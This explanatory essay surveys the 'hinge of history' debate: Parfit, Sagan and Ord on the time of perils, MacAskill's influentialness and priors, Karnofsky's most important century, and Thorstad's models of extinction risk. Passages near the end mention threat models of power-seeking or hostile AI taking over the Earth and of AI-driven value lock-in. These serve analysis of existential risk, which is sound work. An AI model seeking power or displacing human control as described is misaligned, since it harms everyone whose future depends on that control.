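# Is this century uniquely pivotal? Base rates, priors and arguments about particular technologies

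## The claim that this century is decisive, and the tools for putting a number on it

The hinge hypothesis is the claim that people alive today live at the most important time in history. On its broadest reading, events in the present era will do more than those of any other to determine how the whole human future goes. Philosophers and forecasters have debated the hypothesis closely since 2019, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. They disagree about what makes a time important, and about whether the hypothesis refers to the next few centuries, this century, or only the people now living.

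The name "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He predicted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that no other period of human history would matter as much as "the next few centuries". The second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) says "We live during the hinge of history" and gives some reasons: the world has never changed so fast, people will soon be able to transform themselves and their successors, and if they act wisely, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, Parfit said, this may be "the most critical part of the history of the universe", because only humans could found a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could also end their own history.

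Parfit never defended the claim at length. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, finds only assertion in the books and a single argument in the talk, which is that many dangers threaten a species confined to one planet far more than a species spread over several. The simplest example is a very large asteroid. Parfit also spoke of centuries in the plural, so someone could agree with him completely and still expect the decisive moment to come in 2250.

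The debate's other stock phrase, "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a sequence that might repeat on many worlds. Life forms, intelligent creatures evolve, and they invent technology that can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they allow themselves to do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Toby Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) with this passage and applies it to the present. He argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown faster than its wisdom, and that over the next few centuries it will either act to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. "Time of perils" has since become the label for the view that the risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

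Another argument for the hinge hypothesis is based on value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect the arrival of AI more capable than humans to be that event.

### Why anyone wants a probability

A philanthropist who cares about people in the distant future can spend money now or invest it for successors to spend. MacAskill calculates that at a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy grows sevenfold over the same period. And if civilisation might last for billions of years, the money could still affect almost all of that future after a two-century delay. So waiting looks better, unless there are opportunities now that later generations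 will not have.

That is why MacAskill rates a time by its "influentialness", roughly the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. A donor could make the mistake of saving through the hinge of history, or of spending everything today when the hinge is three centuries off and successors could have used the money when it mattered most. Nobody can know which mistake they are making, so the choice depends on how likely each one is. People who give their careers rather than their money face a similar choice between working on the problem directly and recruiting others to work on it later.

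### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters have two ways of arriving at such a likelihood, which psychologists named the inside view and the outside view. Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces them to a 1970s project in Israel, where he had put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

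The private guesses were an inside view, an estimate based on the causes and details of the particular case. The team extrapolated from the number of chapters it had planned and how fast the first two had gone. Fox's second answer was an outside view, an estimate based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way. These similar cases form the reference class, here teams writing a curriculum from scratch, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the base rate, here 40% for failure. Kahneman finds it striking that Fox had known these facts all along and had still guessed about two years, like everybody else.

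*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, and so they neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The textbook project itself is weak support for the outside view, since Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He defends the outside view on the more general ground that, with a well-chosen reference class, it shows roughly where the answer lies.

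The psychologist Philip Tetlock later turned the distinction into a two-step routine. In the example that he and Dan Gardner use to teach it, quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), the task is to estimate how likely the Renzetti family is to own a pet. Most people start with what they know about the Renzettis. A good forecaster first looks up the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and then adjusts that figure up or down based on details about the family.

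Tetlock had data to support this advice from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers on Tetlock's team tagged their forecasts with the principles they had applied. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. The tournament questions were very different from questions about the fate of a century, since most concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away.

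People now also use "outside view" to mean deferring to other reasoners, or looking at a person's behaviour from a third-person perspective. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes a proposal to drop both labels for this reason. Only the original sense, which uses a reference class, yields a base rate.

### From a starting probability to a final one

Tetlock's routine is an informal version of a calculation with exact rules. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a Bayes factor of 1 and should leave the probability of the claim unchanged.

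The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose the prior for some version of the hinge hypothesis is 1 in 1,000, and an argument for it has a Bayes factor of 100. The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, which is a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%. Counting cases shows why the answer is so far from certainty. If 100 out of 100,000 claims are true, and the evidence turns up for every true claim and 1% of the false ones, it turns up for 100 true claims and 999 false ones, because there were so many more false claims to begin with.

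An argument would have to be very strong to justify a factor of 100. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) yields a factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians in one tradition call a factor of 100 "decisive". A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. That ratio is the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor only when the prior odds are even. The paper's calculation uses the standard definition.

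The outside view can usually be treated as the prior and the inside view as the Bayes factor, but there is a risk of counting the same fact twice. If a forecaster picks a reference class of unusually fast-changing centuries because the present one is changing fast, the prior already reflects that fact, and the forecaster cannot use it again as evidence.

### How the choice of reference class changes the base rate

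Every case belongs to many classes. The Renzettis are an American household, but they are also a household in a certain town, of a certain size and with a certain income, and each of these classes has its own rate of pet ownership. The members of a narrower class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them to count, and there is no rule for deciding how narrow the class should be.

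Exactly one century can be the most important (ties aside), so the base rate is one divided by the number of centuries, and the difficulty is deciding which centuries to count. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calculates the odds for several possible counts. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which makes 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, the total doubles, and the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions of centuries and the chance drops below 1 in 10 million.

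The argument with a Bayes factor of 100 raises a prior at the top of that range, 1 in 1,000, to about 9%, and a prior at the bottom, 1 in 10 million, to about 1 in 100,000. Two people could agree completely about the evidence and still differ by almost four orders of magnitude. Much of the dispute over the hinge hypothesis is therefore about the prior. MacAskill treats people now living as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, while several critics prefer priors that give extra weight to early centuries.

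### Existential catastrophe

Many arguments for the hypothesis rest on the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the related term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom applied it to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that ended after some centuries would not qualify, however terrible it was.

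Extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out that humanity will eventually die out, if only through the heat death of the universe, and that an end that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. It would also not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling. Conversely, a nuclear war might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Humanity would survive in both cases but lose most of what its future could have held.

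The word "permanent" makes existential catastrophes hard to count. Greaves observes that someone writing just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that the regime would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. The fossils of other species give us a record of extinctions, but we have no such record of unrecoverable dystopias, and a base rate for extinction does not cover them.

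For risks that persist over time, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. If the hazard rate for existential catastrophe were always 1% per century, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. Seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe falls in exactly the hundredth century is only about 0.4%, because humanity would first have to survive the ninety-nine before it. For people who have reached that century, the chance is 1%. A time of perils is a period of high hazard followed by very low hazard.

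### Chronology of the debate

The dates come from the papers themselves and from EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, an index of writing on the subject.

- September 2019: William MacAskill, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*
- February 2020: Philip Trammell, *Philanthropy timing and the Hinge of History*
- 2020: Toby Ord, *The Precipice*
- September 2020: MacAskill, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (working paper; in print as a book chapter in 2022)
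- November 2020: Buck Shlegeris, *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*
- July 2021: Holden Karnofsky, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*
- August 2022: David Thorstad, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*
- August 2022: Andreas Mogensen, *The hinge of history hypothesis*
- July 2023: Vasco Grilo, *Prior probability of this being the most important century*
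- October 2025: OscarD, *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*

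## What it means for a century to be uniquely pivotal

A century might be the most important in history because its events settle more about the future than those of any other century, or because people living in it can do more good than people at any other time. A century can fit the first meaning but not the second if the people living in it don't know how much depends on it, or can't do anything about it. Writers on the hinge hypothesis have used both meanings and several narrower ones, so two of them can give very different probabilities without disagreeing about any fact.

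### How much a century settles

Under the broadest definition, a century is more pivotal the more of the future its events fix. C. S. Lewis described the extreme case in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage that MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) quotes in a footnote. Lewis wrote that each generation has power over later ones and resists earlier ones when it rebels against tradition. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would live under its choices. Lewis placed this "one dominant age" in the hundredth century AD for the sake of argument, while people who expect AI to bring about value lock-in soon place it roughly now.

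A century can come first in this ranking even if nobody understood or intended what made it pivotal. A war, an asteroid or a new religion would count, even if nobody at the time could have controlled it.

### How much a person can do

MacAskill's influentialness ranks times by what someone could achieve with resources. Under the 2019 post's definition, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living in the first time than to one living in the second, provided the altruist spends it on direct work and doesn't invest it. A longtermist gives most weight to effects on the very distant future. MacAskill measures resources in megajoules of stored, usable energy, so the unit can be grain in the past, oil today and perhaps antimatter later.

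MacAskill's later paper uses a model by Philip Trammell, who studies the timing of philanthropy. In the model, the good a donor does depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. MacAskill treats influentialness as this scale factor and applies it to a particular person at a particular time, because a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities open to a rich donor.

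Measuring influence per person can change which of two centuries counts as more pivotal. The 20th century may have shaped the future more than the 17th, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th, so a single altruist might have had more influence then.

What a generation could achieve by saving does not count towards how pivotal its century is. If money reliably compounds, an early generation can always pass on a larger sum to a later one that has better opportunities. A measure that included saving would therefore favour early times almost automatically, and would not help someone decide whether to save.

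### Power without knowledge

MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of knowing it. This moment would rank very high for how much it settled. MacAskill calls it "pivotal" but not particularly influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into a large amount of expected good. He takes a similar view of most great turning points, such as the period when today's major religions took shape, because people at the time knew too little to use the opportunity. Some of the founders of the United States may be exceptions. John Adams wrote that the institutions they were making "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", so it was vital that they begin right.

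In another of MacAskill's examples, someone in 1910 knows what Hitler will do, has a chance to discourage him from entering politics, and does not take it. This person did not change history, but MacAskill counts them as highly influential because of what they could have done.

The two rankings separate completely if extinction is certain and unpreventable. Suppose astronomers discover that an unstoppable burst of radiation will kill everyone in 2090. This century would almost certainly settle the rest of human history. But the extinction would not increase anyone's influence, since money could only improve lives before 2090. MacAskill says that a risk nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would not help anyone decide what to do. People today would still have more influence than anyone in 2200, but only because no one would be alive then.

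This difference explains part of a disagreement between MacAskill and Toby Ord. In the comments under the 2019 post, Ord proposed a prior thousands of times higher than MacAskill's. MacAskill noticed that they seemed to be assigning probabilities to different propositions. Ord's was that an extinction or lock-in event would happen this century, while MacAskill's was that he was living at the most influential time ever. MacAskill pointed out that a lock-in event might be likely even if people today can do nothing about it and future people can. Ord answered that if humanity did end next century, nobody should be surprised to learn that this century or the next was the most influential. He granted that, strictly speaking, whether either was the most influential would still depend on whether anyone could have influenced the event.

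### Whose beliefs fix the expected good

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by someone's probabilities for them. MacAskill says to use our own probabilities, which makes sense for a donor with money to pass on. Suppose donors think they have a 60% chance of making the right decision about a unit of resources, and that someone in the future will have an 80% chance. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, they should pass the resources on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of value.

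The same reasoning applies to new opportunities. If the donors' best option is worth 1, and the future person has an even chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the donors should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and the donors should spend the resources themselves.

Mogensen objects that this rule does not fit what MacAskill says about people in the past. Judged by what we know now, the hunter-gatherer could have done an enormous amount of expected good, because we can see which action would have done it. Ignorance makes people less likely to pick the best option, but that option is still open to them. The same is true of mistaken moral beliefs. MacAskill relies on both ignorance and moral error when he argues that people in 1600 had little influence. It seems he can reach that conclusion only by using the beliefs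 people held at the time, which he says he does not do.

Mogensen also describes a possible repair, and credits it to a referee and Ben Eggleston. We suppose that the person had tried to do as much good as possible, use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and use ours to estimate how much good to expect from that choice. The hunter-gatherer then has little influence, and the person who could have dissuaded Hitler has a great deal, as MacAskill intended. The 2019 definition was already close to this, since it depends on how much we would value what an altruist of the period would do with the resources.

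### Where spending ends and investing begins

The repaired definition still needs a line between direct spending and investment, and Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has drawn one. MacAskill counts both financial investment and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen asks about similar activities, such as recruiting altruists with money instead of time or making existing altruists more powerful, which seem to be investment too. Yet MacAskill treats the chance to shape lasting values in 1600, for example through religious institutions, as a possible opportunity for direct spending. This is not a contradiction, because someone could persuade people to give up judicial torture without turning them into impartial altruists, but it is hard to see why changing people's values in one of these ways should count as direct spending and the other as investment.

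Longtermists cannot use the natural definition of investing, which is using resources for the sake of a distant payoff, because the distant future is the main reason for almost everything they do. Preventing extinction would count as investment, so opportunities to prevent it would not make a time more influential, and the definition alone would settle whether to spend or invest. The distinction is easier to draw for a donor's money than for careers, research and persuasion, where the same work can do good directly and build up resources for later.

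"More influential" is also ambiguous between the good that direct spending does and the advantage of spending over investing. Suppose that in 1900 a unit of resources would have done 2 units of good if spent and 1 if invested, while today it does 5 either way. Today is more influential by the first measure, but 1900 is by the second, because spending had an advantage of 1 unit then and has none now. Mogensen thinks MacAskill uses the first measure, although a person choosing between spending and saving needs the second. This is one of Mogensen's objections to MacAskill's argument that influence keeps rising.

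### The million most influential people

MacAskill bases his main version of the hinge hypothesis (HH) on this measure. According to HH, people now living rank near the very top for influence "out of a truly astronomical number of people who will ever live". He suggests counting the top million as near the very top.

MacAskill narrows Parfit's "next few centuries" to people now living, because if the hinge were even a hundred years away, that would be a reason to save resources for later. He thinks Parfit would have accepted that, if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential of trillions upon trillions of people. Unless Parfit also thought that humanity was extremely likely to destroy itself, he would have had to give the hinge of history hypothesis (HH) a probability of more than 10%.

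About 8 billion people are alive, so even if the whole top million were alive now, only 1 person in 8,000 would be in it. A reader who claims to be in that group needs to point to something unusual about their own wealth, position or knowledge, as well as about the century.

MacAskill also considers a weaker claim, Restricted-HH, which compares us only with the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. There might be billions or hundreds of billions of them. A random draw, the method he uses for his prior, shows how much the wording matters:

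- With 100 trillion people still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.
- With 100 billion people over the next 1,000 years, it is 1 in 100,000.
- The chance that this century is the most influential of the next ten is 1 in 10.

None of these differences comes from evidence about AI, pathogens or anything else in the present.

### A hinge that assumes survival

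HH includes the claim that humanity's future will be vast, and Mogensen thinks this makes it a different idea from Parfit's. If we knew that HH was true, we would know that humanity will not go extinct for a very long time, so lowering the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit, by contrast, meant a time when humanity's survival is especially uncertain and protecting it is especially urgent.

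MacAskill had partly explained his choice in a note added to the 2019 post in March 2020. He wanted to assess the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who believe in the time of perils or in value lock-in think both parts will probably come true if humanity acts wisely this century, so they should give the combined claim a significant probability. That makes it a fair test of their views as long as they are reasonably hopeful. But someone who thinks humanity has a 99.9% chance of dying out this century can give HH a probability of at most 0.1%, and someone who thinks this is an ordinary century might give it a similarly low probability, although their views of the century are very different.

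Mogensen suggests replacing the actual number of future people with the expected number. Someone can think extinction is quite likely soon and still expect an astronomical population on average, because so many people would live in the futures where humanity survives. This change makes the hypothesis consistent with Parfit's view again, but Mogensen argues that it also makes MacAskill's argument from a low prior fail.

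### Karnofsky's two senses

Holden Karnofsky's version is about a transition that advanced AI could bring about. PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) is his name for AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His Cold Takes blog post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* distinguishes two senses of the phrase.

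This is the most important century for humanity because it brings a transition to a world where "humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events". That role might pass to AI systems with their own objectives or to "digital people", conscious people who exist as software. People alive before the transition would have humanity's best chance to influence what follows. A different century could be the most important one for another species. For chimpanzees, it may have been a century in which humans were beginning to emerge.

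The other sense is about all intelligent life in the galaxy. Whatever takes over from humans might create stable civilisations with locked-in values that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If enough of this lock-in happens this century, no later century could matter as much to anyone. This sense requires more than the human one, and Karnofsky gives it a probability of at least 25%, compared with at least 50% for the human one, assuming someone develops something like PASTA this century.

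Both senses include an ability to act. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky explains that people living now have the chance to affect huge numbers of future people, "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions", and not just that significant events will occur. *The Most Important Century*, an introduction to the series, calls it very unclear whether the outcome would be good or bad, and stresses that it could go many ways. Karnofsky answers the possible objection that earlier centuries also shaped the transition by arguing that actions taken then had much more chaotic and unpredictable effects than actions taken close to the event.

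The length of the period matters too. Karnofsky notes that if history keeps speeding up, the first bacteria could have lived in the most important 5-billion-year period, someone in the Scientific Revolution in the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 in the most important decade, without contradiction.

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that none of this supplies a measure for comparing centuries, and calls for one that does not depend on specific facts about this century. Karnofsky calls this the most important century "due to" the transition, which mixes the definition with the argument for it. The critique compares this to calling 4 the most important number because it equals 2+2. It also cites a passage where Karnofsky treats a forecast of galactic settlement in 100,000 years as equivalent to his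 own "in the scheme of things". That may be fair for a claim about an era, but it cannot be for a claim about this century.

Readers of Karnofsky's post on forecasting AI questioned him about the same gap. One commenter objected that predicting transformative AI this century is very different from ranking the century above all others. Even if AI brings a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, the commenter argued, the probability that this century ranks first depends on how many more revolutions of that size would come before a stable galactic civilisation. The commenter thought that number could change the probability by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but would hardly affect what anyone should do now.

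If ten equally large revolutions followed, each in its own century, this century's would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being the most important. Another commenter thought the revolutions would probably not be so spread out. AI might speed up progress enough to put a large fraction of them in the same century, which would then be the most important even if AI itself was not the biggest revolution. This commenter saw no real way to argue for a probability as low as 10%. Karnofsky made a similar argument and agreed that the two claims are different, but he kept his phrase because "extraordinarily important century" did not convey how strong the claim was. The original commenter still saw a wider gap between the claims than Karnofsky did, mainly because they thought value lock-in was less likely this century. The size of the gap therefore depends on what happens after transformative AI arrives,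 which a forecast of its arrival date does not settle.

### Whether being very influential is enough

If people now living have enormous influence over the future, it may seem not to matter whether this century is the most pivotal or whether somebody in the year 40,000 will have even more influence. Karnofsky similarly says that the general idea of his series would still be importantly right if something even more remarkable happened 5 billion years from now.

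MacAskill replies that the weaker claim, that this century is among the most influential, is not much easier to believe. A century is ten times as likely to be among the ten most influential as to be the most influential, but that is still very unlikely if the number of centuries is huge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of AI implies that we live at the most influential time, so people who hold it can't retreat to the weaker claim, and anyone who doubts the stronger claim has to doubt their view as well. If a more influential time is coming, altruists can also save their resources for it instead.

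The last of these answers works only if the resources can reach people in the future. Greg Lewis made this point in the comments on the 2019 post, and it led MacAskill to formulate Restricted-HH. MacAskill accepts that what we should do doesn't depend on how influential past people were, or on how influential people a million years from now will be if we are certain that we can't pass anything on to them. He is wary of such certainty, because a fund that lasted much longer than 1,000 years might end up owning a significant fraction of the world's wealth. He also thinks that the usual arguments for the hinge hypothesis, such as fast economic growth and life on a single planet, apply about as well to the next few centuries as to today.

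Whether this century is the most pivotal or just unusually pivotal matters more for some decisions than for others. It may matter little to someone choosing a cause. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that it might be right to put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hypothesis were true, whether its probability is 30% or 0.1%. Someone deciding when to spend may also need to know how much more pivotal this century is than later ones. In MacAskill's example, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns did not diminish, spending now would be better only if a unit of resources did more than 17,000 times as much good today as it would then. Diminishing returns and the risk of losing the fund would lower that figure, but it would still not be enough for this century to be slightly more pivotal than later times.

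| Version | What it assumes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| This century settles more than any other | Nothing about whether anyone can steer events | Ord's prior for extinction or lock-in comes closest |
| The next few centuries are the most important | The decisive period may last for centuries | Parfit |
| We live at the most influential time | A line between spending and investing, and a rule about whose beliefs count | MacAskill in 2019 |
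| HH: we are among the million most influential people ever | The same, plus a vast future that actually happens | MacAskill |
| HH with a vast expected future | Extinction may still come soon | Mogensen, as a repair |
| Restricted-HH: the same ranking over the next 1,000 years | Later times are out of reach | MacAskill, in reply to Lewis |
| Most important century for humanity | Humans as we know them stop being the main force, and people now can shape how | Karnofsky |
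| Most important century for intelligent life in the galaxy | Enough lock-in this century to shape a galactic civilisation | Karnofsky |
| A very influential time | No ranking against other times | Critics of MacAskill, and Karnofsky as a fallback |

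## Why a dangerous century need not be a pivotal one

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Even if he is right, that alone would not make this century stand out, because later centuries could be just as dangerous. MacAskill points out that if risk will be even higher later, the later period may matter more. If risk stays high permanently, humanity probably has no long future to protect. A dangerous century is pivotal only if the period after it is different. On the time of perils view, that period is safe, and on the value lock-in view, humanity can no longer change course.

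### What it is worth to make one century safer

The philosopher David Thorstad works through the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

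v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

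fr × v/r = fv

The result does not depend on r. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future that survival makes possible is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only v.

Someone in any other century who cuts that century's risk by the same fraction also gains fv. On these assumptions, no century is more pivotal than any other, however dangerous they all are.

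Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them do not help people who think risk is high:

- Measuring the cut in percentage points makes things worse for them. Going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.
- Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century, and not just this one, gains five-ninths of v.
- If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 49,950v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

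### What changes if the danger ends

The result is very different if risk falls to a low level q after this century. The chance of surviving the century still goes up by fr, but survival is now worth v/q, so the gain is f·v·r/q. With Ord's one in six for r, 1 in 10,000 for q, and a 1% cut in this century's risk, the gain is about 17v, compared with 0.01v if risk stayed at one in six for ever. The same work is roughly 1,700 times as valuable because later centuries are safer.

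The danger also has to end soon. If it lasts for N centuries, counting this one, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than fv. The second covers the safe ones, and it shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to get through all the other dangerous centuries first. With twenty dangerous centuries, humanity's chance of surviving the nineteen after this one is about 3%, and the gain drops from 17v to about 0.5v. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The person facing the weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving, while the one facing the year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

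The formula gives these gains for a 1% cut in a risk of one in six:

| Risk per century once the danger ends | 1 dangerous century | 5 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.17v | 0.09v | 0.01v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17v | 8v | 0.5v |
| 1 in 10 million | 17,000v | 8,000v | 520v |

Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would last only about a million more years on average. People who expect civilisation to last for billions of years must assume a risk closer to the one in the bottom row.

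Even in that row, a long period of danger can make a later century more pivotal than this one. If there are twenty dangerous centuries and the risk afterwards is 1 in 10,000, people who reach the last dangerous century can gain 17v by cutting its risk by 1%. That is about thirty times what the same cut gains today.

The time of perils view requires the danger to end within a few centuries at most, ideally within this one, and risk to fall by a factor of a thousand or more and then stay low. MacAskill's 2019 post adds the condition that altruists today must be unusually well placed to reduce the risk, perhaps because so few others are working on it.

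### Reasons to expect risk to fall

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. But future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why, and he examines three explanations.

The first is space settlement, the argument from Parfit's talk. It would protect humanity against asteroids and other natural disasters, but Ord puts natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, so removing all of it would hardly change his estimate of one in six for total risk. Most of that total comes from AI and engineered pathogens. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth, and he thinks people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. A settlement many light years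 away would be better protected, since it might have years of warning, but he expects interstellar settlement to take many millennia.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares some of his pessimism. He suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". AI could be one, by making settlement possible sooner than Thorstad expects. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up its own development. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. That would answer the objection about time, but only for someone who already expects AI to transform technology.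 Settlement would also not protect against a hostile AI that could send its own spacecraft.

The second explanation is growing wisdom, which Sagan and Ord hope will catch up with humanity's power. Thorstad objects that neither says much about what this would involve or why it would happen quickly. He tests the idea on some of the virtues Ord hopes humanity as a whole will acquire, including unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everybody, it would count at most twenty times as many people when deciding how much to spend on safety. But in the example above, risk has to fall by a factor of about 1,700.

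This comparison is loose because the importance a government gives to a risk is different from the size of the risk. Two rivals might end an arms race by signing a treaty, without either caring twenty times as much about the world. But anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why the rivals would sign, and why nobody would break the treaty over the next thousand centuries. Thorstad's point about patience is harder to answer. Safety for the sake of the distant future would require large sacrifices now, and voters would probably throw out a government that was much more patient than they were.

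The third explanation is economic, and Thorstad counts it among the best arguments for the time of perils. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed it in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rich society should move workers and research from consumption to safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk at any time is

δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and the other symbols are constants. Risk can rise for some centuries while C grows. If safety reduces risk quickly enough, risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

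Thorstad objects that technology causes the risks from AI and pathogens, and that consumption is a poor stand-in for it. Technology contributes to both safety and consumption, so a society cannot simply trade one for the other. Some protective technology is also dangerous. A system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord is among those who think research on it would be a bad idea. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society divides its resources optimally. In practice, each country pays for all of its own safety work but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others.

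EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a more concrete list of measures from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would protect people against biological attack. Advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter, and local production would let supply chains regrow after a disaster. Several of these are better candidates than asteroid deflection because protections such as air filters are hard to turn into weapons. But Shulman doesn't estimate how soon each measure would arrive or how completely it would work, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century leaves very little room for failure.

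### An order kept by AI

The last two items on Shulman's list are about AI. AI systems that share human goals would block threats from systems that do not. They could also keep policies stable, for example by enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Unlike wealth or wisdom, such systems would directly explain why risk falls far and soon, and doesn't rise again.

Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, on the ground that it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. His other objections therefore don't touch the version of the time of perils that is most common among people who worry about AI. David Bernard examines that version in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) and lists 18 premises it may need. Six concern the danger now, for example that some AI developer will deploy a system that seeks power. Another five concern the fall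 in risk:

- AI that is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, can deal with all the other existential risks.
- It can also stop any misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
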